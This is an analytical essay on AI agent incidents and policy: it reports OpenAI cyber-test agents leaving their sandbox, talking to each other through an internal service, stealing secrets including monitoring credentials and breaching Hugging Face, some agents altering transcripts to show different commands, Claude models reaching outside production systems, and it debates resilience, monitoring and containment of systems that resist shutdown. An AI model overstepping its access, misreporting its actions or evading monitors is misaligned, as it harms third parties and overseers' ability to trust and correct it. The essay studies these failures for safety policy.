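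The lasting damage seems modest for an intrusion of this size. Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets of test solutions, but found no tampering with the models and datasets its users download. But SANS's *SEC536*, a security training course, reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware.

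This outcome was due partly to Hugging Face's response and partly to the agents' narrow aim. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal gang with the same administrator rights could have deleted data or held it for ransom long before the 58 hours were up.

### The alarms OpenAI had already received

OpenAI could have stopped the tests two weeks before the break-in. When an alarm went off on 27 June, responders found that agents in ExploitGym were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

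Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs, and the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) goes further. The dates support that reading. Measured from the unauthorised internet access on 26 May, detection took hardly any time, but OpenAI did not shut the tests down until 55 days later.

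OpenAI had a monitoring tool and people on duty, but it seems to have lacked an agreed view that agents passing notes to each other was an incident, and a rule about when to stop a test. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't understand the significance of the messages when they dealt with the July outage. It also says that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

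The repair in early July dealt with the route the agents had used, but not with their tendency to look for one. OpenAI removed a shared password, blocked the vulnerable functions and rebuilt the service. Within about a day of OpenAI restarting its cyber tests, agents were back on the internet. Some ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the earlier messages and internet access were available. A cautious restart would have included checking whether the agents still tried to get out, as well as whether the old route was closed.

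OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in almost by accident. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July, but Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates it to 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to ask it to revoke some Hugging Face passwords that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because an intruder had stolen them. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said the FBI already knew of the attack by the time OpenAI noticed.

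Even after the alarm went off at 12:03 on 19 July, responders were slow compared with the agents. They began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, and took full control of the machine running their sandbox. They reached the secrets at 14:43. Stopping the tests within half an hour of the alarm would probably have prevented both breaches.

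OpenAI's new procedure aims for roughly that speed. Software that reads the models' written reasoning and watches their actions is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

OpenAI says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and the person who received the alarm on 27 June let the test continue. The rule that staff should stop the activity when in doubt is probably the more important change.

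### Why the preventive controls gave way

The access restrictions that failed did so because of weaknesses in one shared internal service. OpenAI let agents fetch software through it so that they wouldn't need the internet, but the agents used it to get online and to talk to each other, both of which the restrictions were meant to prevent. OpenAI now plans to enforce network limits separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding system.

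Because of a configuration error at Hugging Face, a stolen credential carried administrator rights over several groups of machines. noze considers this and two other ordinary misconfigurations more important than the previously unknown software flaws that the agents found. If that is right, least privilege would have prevented a good deal of damage at Hugging Face, although it would not have kept the agents inside OpenAI's sandbox.

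The incident is weaker evidence about guardrails, since OpenAI had removed many of them on purpose. In later experiments, its usual instructions and software for customers cut the agents' tendency to break into other systems to less than 1% of the original level. These results are preliminary and come from a test that OpenAI designed after the incident. One percent of 700 attackers would still be seven, and any of them could share a discovery with the rest.

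Any training the models had received about staying within their instructions failed. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security. The alignment failure and the response failure both contributed, because the agents' behaviour created the danger and the responders' decision on 27 June allowed it to continue.

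Having a person approve each action would have been impractical. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from a campaign that lasted 108 hours. At 33 seconds each, the time people took with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, one reviewer would have needed 161 hours without a break. OpenAI offers customers a second model that checks risky actions and either blocks them or asks the user, but the agents in these tests ran without it. OpenAI found that this check would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs the company examined.

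### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own cyber tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and, on 30 July, disclosed three incidents. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a different organisation's production systems. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic.

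Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the configuration of the test environment had left the internet open, so the models did not need an unknown software flaw to get online. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. This undermines any guardrail that relies on the model recognising a real target, because it gives the model a reason to think there are none.

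The earliest incidents happened in April, so they went unnoticed for between 80 and 120 days. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations, and the two it reached had not detected anything.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, puts the number of affected runs at six, or about 1 in 23,500. Spot checks would probably have missed them, since a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including one. Anthropic found them by searching for internet access. It might have found them in April if it had checked that the environment was actually sealed, which would have taken much less work than reading 141,006 runs.

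OpenAI's disclosure therefore led Anthropic to detect incidents that its own controls had missed for months. Anthropic published its findings nine days after the disclosure. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, the three organisations might still not know about the incidents.

### The Medicare portal and the cost of late notice

The third case is the unauthorised access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the access. These dates alone don't show which controls were in place, so the case is mainly evidence about how long notification took.

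OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to detect the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. In July, it had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Some of the difference may be justified, for example by the time needed to establish what happened. But an organisation that hasn't detected an intrusion can't replace its passwords or check its records until somebody tells it, so each day the developer waits delays the response.

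| Case | Controls present | What failed | What limited the harm | Delay to detection | Delay to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, at OpenAI | Access restrictions, reduced guardrails, response capacity | Access restrictions; the response on 27 June | Little until OpenAI stopped the tests | Nine days from the first theft to the discovery of OpenAI's part | Told Hugging Face the same day |
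| Hugging Face break-in, at Hugging Face | Access restrictions, response capacity | Access restrictions; escalation of alerts | Response, by cutting network access | At most 58 hours | Public notice three days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic's tests | Access restrictions, on paper | The environment was open to the internet | Unclear | About 80 to 120 days for the earliest | At most nine days after OpenAI's announcement prompted the search |
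| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days after OpenAI knew |

Hugging Face, which was under attack and had its own monitoring, had the shortest delay. It is a technology company with a security team and the machines to run a large model, so other victims may do much worse. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

### How far the evidence goes

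The four cases in the table are too few to give a failure rate for any control. Lowenstein Sandler similarly says that the two laboratories' disclosures do not establish an industry pattern. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's review also happened during cyber tests, in which the developer asks a model to attack something. An agent that handles invoices has fewer reasons to break into another company, though it might still try to get past its limits. In May, an OpenAI agent in an ordinary training run tried to break into the shared internal service because it couldn't open files it needed for a spreadsheet.

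These cases also include only incidents that somebody noticed. If an agent copied files from a company with poor logs and the developer never searched its own records, the incident would go undetected and would not appear in any table. The detection delays above are therefore probably shorter than those of agent incidents in general. Controls that worked are also missing, because few companies announce that a sandbox contained an agent. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants those companies to log such cases systematically, with independent investigation of the worst.

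Much of the record comes from the companies involved. Wijk and colleagues provide the main outside check, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without the report noting it. Whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were any good lay outside their remit, so the account of the alarm on 27 June rests on OpenAI's own word. (A company inventing a story would hardly have chosen one that makes it look so careless.)

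The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to read more than 1,000 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work, but could not rule out that it had misled them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, an investigator should prefer records that the agent can't alter, such as the network logs Hugging Face used to rule out bulk copying of one of its databases.

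### The pauses and a shelved release

On 25 July, five days after connecting its agents with Hugging Face, OpenAI decided to stop all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. Even a developer that controls every copy of a model can take more than a week to find them all.

The company later paused other training as well, and Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations. Both steps are forms of containment, which reduce the danger only while they last unless the developer uses the time to repair something. Halting evaluations also deprives a developer of tests it needs to find out what its models can do. But Anthropic's test environment was itself the source of the harm, so it made sense to stop until someone had checked the connections.

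OpenAI also reportedly shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Prevention worked as intended here, since the company found a problem before customers had the model and accepted the lost revenue. The case also shows why a developer can't give up testing after an incident like July's.

But the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release either. Withholding a model from release protects people from customers' misuse of it and from mistakes it makes while customers use it, but doesn't contain it during the developer's own tests, which is when the agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out.

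## Whether resilience should come first when harm may be catastrophic

People were able to repair most of the damage from the July break-in because Hugging Face could replace its stolen keys and rebuild its machines. Some writers want governments to rely mainly on resilience even for the worst harms AI might cause, such as an engineered epidemic or a system that nobody can switch off. Whether that is wise depends on how much people could do after such a harm began.

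### The argument in four premises

The case for resilience has four premises:

1. Prevention leaves residual risk.
2. People can limit or repair much of the harm that results.
3. They can do this only if they have built the capacity beforehand.
4. That capacity costs less than restrictions that would reduce the harm by as much.

The first three support the modest conclusion that governments and companies should add resilience to prevention wherever it is worth the money. Few people dispute this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, lists resilience last among its five policy pillars and adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

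The strong conclusion, that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risk, requires all four premises to be true of catastrophes as well as of ordinary incidents.

"Much of the harm" could mean many of the incidents or much of the total damage. If 999 of 1,000 AI incidents each did $1 million of fully repairable damage and the last did $10 billion of irreparable damage, people could repair 99.9% of the incidents but only about 9% of the damage. Anyone who judged resilience by its record in ordinary incidents would be far too optimistic about it.

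The cost comparison also depends on how much harm a response can prevent. If an epidemic response programme would prevent 20% of the deaths from an attack, a restriction that costs the same would save more lives on average if it made the attack more than 20% less likely.

### Why a single chokepoint is brittle

The best-known case for the strong conclusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They want policymakers to reject nonproliferation and make resilience "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks".

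Like Wildavsky, they doubt that anyone can identify the risks of AI well enough before people start using it. Their other reasons concern nonproliferation itself. The knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread widely and, like Toner, they expect enforcement to get harder as training gets cheaper. If somebody leaks a model's weights, or a safety technique fails, a country that relied on keeping AI in few hands has little else to protect it. Concentration also creates weaknesses. When many products run on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

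Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to cover limits on who may have a model, techniques that remove dangerous abilities from models, and limits on how other developers may retrain them. They accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests can deter casual attackers, but they would put the main defences where an attack does its damage, for example in mail filters or in the checks on people who order dangerous materials.

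In a May 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, also for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. States can guard the chokepoint for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but doing so has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, and Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to control open-weight releases and paid access to capable models, and might end up licensing research.

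In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects a political conflict over this. Without intervention, open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that frontier models pose today, but many people find the likely interventions almost as appalling as the risks.

Spreading out the defences is an advantage against attacks whose damage stays where it happens. If 100 hospitals each have an 80% chance of withstanding a wave of ransomware, about 20 will have to close for a while, but their patients can go to the other 80. Spreading the defences helps much less when one breach is enough to cause a catastrophe, because every part then has to hold, and a single failure can be as complete as the failure of a chokepoint. If 99 out of 100 DNA suppliers screen their orders for dangerous sequences, an attacker can try the one that doesn't.

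### What resilience costs

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience requires significant investment, but call it far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, without giving figures for either. Their long list of investments includes AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems. They also say that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, although they included transparency requirements for developers among the resilience measures in their 2025 essay.

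They are more convincing when they argue that restrictions can do harm that no budget records. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a back door into private communications, because criminals could use encryption too. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have held back a technology that now protects almost everyone.

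The comparison is still incomplete because it compares resilience only with the strictest kind of nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention, and they think voluntary testing before a model's release could give defenders time to prepare. Their view of what a few months can achieve is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. A government can adopt measures like these and also invest in resilience.

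In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic AI risk because nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probabilities, and the effects of each policy are also very uncertain. If they are right, nobody can show that resilience costs less than an equally effective restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor have another argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. They prefer robust policies, meaning ones that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Most of the resilience measures they list, such as early warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers, pass this test. The exception is a group of measures that would make powerful AI more widely available, including open model releases. They admit that these measures could make it harder to control a superintelligent AI, one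 far more capable than people. They would pursue these measures cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

That is a weak safeguard for open releases, which nobody can recall. By the time a government had reason to change course, the models it was worried about might be on thousands of private machines. *Radical Optionality* argues for keeping governments' options open, partly because of profound uncertainty about what transformative AI will be able to do. Someone who accepts that reasoning should want much stronger grounds for an irreversible release than for a six-month delay.

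Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs action from far more people than nonproliferation does, and that the US federal government isn't known for coordinating such efforts well. A government that can enforce a single nonproliferation order but can't coordinate dozens of agencies may get more protection from the order, at least for a time.

### Thompson's doubt

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has seen about AI. He agrees that it fits much of the evidence, such as average economic growth and US unemployment still under 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared.

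Thompson then asks what follows if the essay is wrong. His main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gives recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. If it does, dangerous capabilities could appear faster than laws and institutions can adapt.

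Kapoor and Narayanan quote Thompson as saying he can understand treating AI as an abnormal technology, which would compel the government to create "extraordinary regulations" against selling products that are too dangerous. They think he supports such rules but is vague about which ones. They suggest three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it acts on anticipated harms, it burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and it bypasses the normal processes of government. An act of Congress against publishing the weights of hazardous models would have the first two marks. A presidential emergency order doing the same would have all three and need a stronger justification.

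This is a useful test of how much a policy intrudes on people's freedom. But it counts acting on anticipated harm against a policy, even when the harm would be irreversible and acting afterwards would be too late. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they don't say how much easier it should be to justify when the harm can't be undone.

The two sides disagree less than their labels imply. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run and that the transition won't be smooth by default. They note that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They add that attackers don't have to go through the slow organisational changes that delay AI's effects on the economy. Attacks could therefore rise sharply while labour statistics stay stable, which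 limits what anyone can conclude from the economic record that Thompson finds reassuring.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim concerns how technology and society affect each other. Thompson asks whether AI is "normal", but they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The disagreement that matters for policy is over speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a loop of self-improvement within two to 10 years, ending in models that make most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor assume irrelevant.

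*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, rejects its premises, arguing that AI could spread slowly and still be unlike any earlier technology. It nevertheless accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because defenders mustn't slow down while their adversaries speed up. The case for better defences therefore holds on either view of AI, but the case against restricting AI depends much more on Narayanan and Kapoor being right.

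### Harm that allows no second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) set out the classic objection to relying on resilience. An existential risk could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People have learned to live with most dangers by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and doing better next time. Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks, because there would be no chance to learn from the mistake. People would instead have to foresee new kinds of threat and accept the burdens of preventing them.

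Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a superintelligent system built with anything like present methods to pursue goals its makers never intended, and they think people would lose the resulting conflict. Engineers can practise on weaker systems, but the first system strong enough to defeat them must work as intended because they won't get another attempt. On this view, nobody could manage such a loss of control, and the only good plan is not to build the system.

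Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then settled the question with further measurements. By contrast, no measurement now can tell us whether nuclear war will happen in the next decade. *AI is Not Normal Technology* puts AI closer to nuclear war than to the asteroid.

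When the answer will come matters more for policy. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking, for any proposal, whether the evidence is likely to arrive before the risk is locked in. The astronomers had about seven years to spare. If an AI system behaves well in tests but badly once it has power, the decisive evidence could be the loss of control itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations don't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and that deception is an engineering problem that AI can help to solve. The July incident partly supports both sides. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in testing, before the main model had customers or responsibilities, but the test itself caused the damage.

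Bostrom's argument is hard to fault, but it applies to the final outcome, not to every step before it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki break one route to disaster into stages: something hazardous happens, it has serious effects, the effects spread, and attempts to intervene fail. The result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which becomes existential only if people also fail to preserve or restore what a viable future requires. Financial collapse or a regional war doesn't automatically lead to extinction, because people live in many places and some can adapt.

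Response capacity can break this chain in several places. Suppose the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 1 in 100, and the chance that people then fail to recover is 1 in 10. The chance of an existential outcome is 1 in 1,000, and halving either of the two numbers reduces it to 1 in 2,000. So preparing to recover can be worth as much as prevention even against extinction. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody knows the real ones.)

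If prevention and resilience cost the same, there is still a reason to prefer prevention. Halving the chance of the catastrophe also halves the chance of harms that humanity would survive but better recovery could not undo, such as hundreds of millions of deaths.

One of the Sienickis' outcomes could come about without a disaster. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they had permanently lost any real influence over their future, and emergency teams might never have an obvious event to respond to. Preventing this outcome would mean keeping the ability to take decisions back, and using it from time to time.

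### Managing a loss of control

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University uses the definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. He agrees that no response plan can help when regaining control is impossible. But he thinks that in many incidents it would be possible, though extremely costly, and that security engineering could make it possible in others.

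He also separates accidental from adversarial incidents. In an accidental one, many AI systems might react to each other too quickly for people to intervene, like trading programs in a market crash. The response he describes is a circuit breaker, which automatically cuts connections when activity passes a set limit and which people can reset quickly. In an adversarial incident, a system works against the people trying to stop it. This requires planned escalation, where officials authorise each step and keep it in force until they have confirmed that the danger is over.

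Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by severity.

| Class | Against an adversarial system | Against an accident | Damage from the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, required human checks | At most, disruption to a single data centre |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing up national networks | Severe, including broken supply chains |
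| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Possibly billions of people short of food, water or medical care |

He suggests using a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much harm as the measures would do. Once a system is contained, responders have to remove the threat before they restore anything, or they will face the same threat again. OpenAI had this problem on a small scale in July, when its agents got online again within about a day of the restart.

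The paper describes two forms of resilience. The first, resilience to the incident, means preserving the physical and institutional conditions that make containment possible. Gruetzemacher draws on RAND researchers who argue that people don't need to outsmart a superintelligent system if their defences depend on physical and mathematical limits it can't get around. For example, every large power plant could keep a manual shutdown that can't be bypassed over a network, and could require two people to be physically present to restart it. Autonomous robots could be built to stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from equipment under human control.

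This is the paper's partial answer to Yudkowsky and Soares. A manual switch works only if a person is willing to use it, and Gruetzemacher accepts that a rogue system could still manipulate and persuade people. His examples also assume that systems that are secure today would withstand a superintelligence. Someone would have to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep containment possible, and he doesn't know which organisation could do it. The disagreement is about how many routes to permanent loss of control people can identify and close in advance, and nobody has tested that against the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

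The other form is resilience to the containment measures. Stockpiles of food and medicine, backup power, and plans to keep the government working make a shutdown less harmful, which makes it easier for leaders to order one in time.

The calculation is the same one the online shop made before pausing refunds. If a network shutdown would do $200 billion of damage and the incident would do $1 trillion, the shutdown is worthwhile once the chance that the threat is real exceeds 20%. If preparation cuts the damage from the shutdown to $50 billion, the threshold falls to 5%. If investigators initially put the chance at 1% and new evidence doubles it every day, the better-prepared government can act after a little over two days instead of a little over four.

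A government that acts on a 5% chance that a threat is real will be responding to a false alarm about 19 times out of 20. That is tolerable only if shutdowns have come to cause little disruption, and people who have sat through several may refuse to cooperate with the next. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before any class 2 measure, but notes that nobody may be able to reach it quickly. In a fast incident, a government might have to act before it has that confidence.

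Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable, meaning that governments could start on it now, before settling whether to pause AI. The claim has some merit, because a food reserve is useful in many other disasters. But he reports that researchers have worked out ways to feed people after a global catastrophe and that no state has acted on them. He also suggests that strong defences might deter an AI system that weighs its chances before trying to take control, which is possible but untested.

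The framework's largest omission is detection and verification. It begins when people already know they have lost control, and the events at OpenAI show how long it can take to find out. It also doesn't work out how countries would coordinate, although a system running in several countries could survive a shutdown in one.

### Three cases

The strength of the argument for resilience depends on whether people can detect a harm in time, contain it and repair it.

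| | AI-assisted fraud | Engineered pathogen | System that resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable in time? | Often, because money goes missing | Perhaps, but the infection may have spread for weeks | Uncertain, especially if the system hides what it does |
| Containable? | Often, if the bank acts quickly | Depends on how it spreads and what treatments exist | Probably on its developer's machines, much less surely elsewhere |
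| Repairable? | Mostly | Not the deaths | Not if people lose control for good |
| Conclusion that survives | Strong | Modest | Modest |

The case for putting resilience first is strong for fraud. Suppose a criminal uses a model to imitate a supplier, and a firm sends $20,000 to the wrong account. If banks held first payments to a new recipient for 24 hours and this saved 60% of the money that criminals would otherwise take, restricting models would have to prevent 60% of the losses to do as much, which is implausible when open-weight models can already write a convincing email. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model can't distinguish a marketer's request from a fraudster's, so a strict rule would also mainly burden marketers. Mail filters and browser warnings work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

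Compensation can cover the firm's loss, though somebody still has to pay for it. The main danger to this approach is the volume of fraud. If AI increased the number of frauds a hundredfold, filters could probably keep up but bank investigators couldn't, and a refund that arrives after six months may be too late for a small business. Guardrails that slow down casual criminals would still be worth having as a secondary measure.

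With a pathogen, delay does much more damage. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every four days, 800 have been infected by day 12 and 12,800 by day 28. A good surveillance system could allow a response on day 12 instead of day 28, and stocks of protective equipment could slow the spread afterwards. These measures could save many lives, so the modest conclusion holds easily. But the strong conclusion fails if "resilience" means what people do after prevention has failed, because nothing they do then can reverse the deaths.

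Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience broadly, to include making harm less likely after a shock such as the release of a dangerous model. So their resilience measures against biological attacks include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. All three are prevention if the event to prevent is an outbreak rather than the model's release. Much of the dispute about pathogens is therefore about whether to put prevention at the model or at the laboratory supplier.

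There is a good case for screening orders at the supplier, because an attacker needs more than information, and screening also stops people who never used AI. But one careless supplier can undo it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is widely available online. That understates what a model might add. If AI lets more people get as far as placing an order, the same screening will face more attempts and miss more of them. Since nobody can repair the harm from a successful attack, it makes sense to restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities of AI, screen orders as well, and be ready to respond if both fail.

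A system that resists shutdown could be anything from a nuisance to the end of human control. If it runs only on its developer's machines, staff can cut the power, and practice makes a great difference. Resilience is clearly valuable in this case, and the July incident is a reason to invest in it. If copies are running in several countries, containment may require the class 1 or class 2 measures, and would do serious harm even if it succeeded. If the system can defeat every measure, resilience can help only through what people built beforehand, such as the manual switches at power plants.

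Nobody will know in advance which of these situations they will face. This uncertainty supports the modest conclusion, because resilience that is useless in the worst case may be decisive in the others. It counts against the strong conclusion, because putting resilience first means accepting more incidents in exchange for handling them better, and one of those incidents could be impossible to handle. The open releases that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would add to this risk. Developers of systems that might resist shutdown need to establish that they can control those systems before building or connecting them, and prepare to contain them in case that judgment is wrong.

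## Who has reason, and who has a duty, to build response capacity

Suppose an AI developer could hire a round-the-clock team to stop runaway agents. The team would cost $10 million a year and reduce the expected damage by $25 million. But only $4 million of that saving would go to the developer. The other $21 million would go to its customers and to strangers whose systems the agents might otherwise break into. Society as a whole would gain $15 million a year from the team, while the developer would lose $6 million, so it has little financial reason to hire one. (These figures are invented.)

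### Why organisations build too little

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that this problem exists throughout the AI industry. Many people benefit a little when a company can respond well to a failure, but the burden falls on whoever has to slow down, limit a product or keep staff on standby. Making the developer pay for harm to others would narrow this gap. In the example, the developer would hire the team if it had to pay for at least 29% of that harm.

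Shared capacity is also vulnerable to free-riding. Twenty hospitals could set up a joint centre for AI incidents for $1 million a year. If each hospital gained $100,000 a year from it, they could pay $50,000 each and all be better off. But a hospital that refuses to pay still benefits from the warnings the centre publishes, and if enough hospitals refuse, the centre will not be funded.

Response capacity also looks like waste until there is an incident. If a company has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, a manager who stays four years has a 66% chance of leaving before one happens. That manager can cut the response team, show an immediate saving and probably never have to explain the decision.

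Mengesha adds that companies dislike writing down exactly when they would stop a model, because a written rule limits their freedom to decide later and weakens their position with regulators and competitors. The rule may also be too strict, causing so many false alarms that there is pressure to loosen it, or too loose, letting harm build up.

Uncertainty about what others will do makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate policy in which players pay into a common fund that must reach a threshold to avoid a disaster. When players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even though they would all have preferred to cooperate. AI companies don't know how much preparation is enough either. However, there are only a few leading developers and they deal with each other repeatedly, so they may cooperate more easily than strangers in a laboratory.

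Mengesha finds the same imbalance in the safety policies that leading developers publish. They concentrate on prevention, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards before release. They also set out what a company will do when its own test results reach certain limits. But each policy covers one company and treats each type of hazard separately, so it may have no plan for a cyberattack that disables the safety controls in a biology laboratory. Companies also don't know what the others would do in a crisis.

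The paper describes these policies as firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. That is no longer quite true of Anthropic. In February 2026, it changed its policy so that it no longer pledges to pause development in such cases if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If competition can weaken a company's preventive commitments, others have more reason to prepare for those commitments to fail.

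Mengesha claims that the next dollar may do more good if spent on coordinating the response, but doesn't want to replace prevention and accepts that it still matters most for existential risk.

### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha's proposal is a public register of what organisations would do in a range of possible AI crises. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent technical panel, whose members rotate, writes a library of scenarios. In one of them, an AI agent might have broken into hospitals' scheduling software through a cloud company.
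2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans in a standard format. Each plan gives the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. The organisations practise their plans. The panel uses what they learn from these drills and from real incidents to revise the scenarios.

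Comparing plans can reveal problems that nobody would find by reading them separately, because each plan can be reasonable on its own. In the hospital scenario, the developer might plan to stop its agent once the cloud company's logs confirm the break-in. The cloud company might plan to share its logs with the developer whenever the hospitals agree. The hospitals would agree, but nobody's plan includes asking them. The hospitals may also be able to work on paper for only 12 hours, while the cloud company needs 48 hours to restore the software.

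The registry borrows from older systems for managing dangerous events. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common 0-to-7 scale for nuclear events, so officials in different countries don't have to agree on terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations give a government 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization after it assesses an outbreak as a possible international emergency. The United States gives each sector of critical infrastructure, such as energy or water, a lead agency with permanent channels for sharing information.

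These systems show that countries can agree on common terms and on a duty to raise the alarm. They offer less support for a promise to shut down a profitable product in a future crisis, because the health regulations mainly require a government to report an event that is already happening, which is easier to check. Mengesha also notes that AI incidents are harder to classify than outbreaks or reactor accidents, and that the older systems had decades to build trust. Even with that time, countries' ability to carry out the health regulations lags behind what they have formally agreed to do.

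A company might file an impressive plan that it doesn't intend to follow, which economists call cheap talk. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond, money it would lose if it failed to act when its own threshold was reached.

The bond would have to be large. Suppose that carrying out a plan would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales, and that a developer who does nothing has a 50% chance of being caught. The developer has a financial reason to act only if it would lose more than $100 million when caught. A bond of that size would also tempt the developer to set its threshold very high, or to avoid looking for evidence that the threshold has been reached, so the authority would need to review the thresholds as well as the promised actions.

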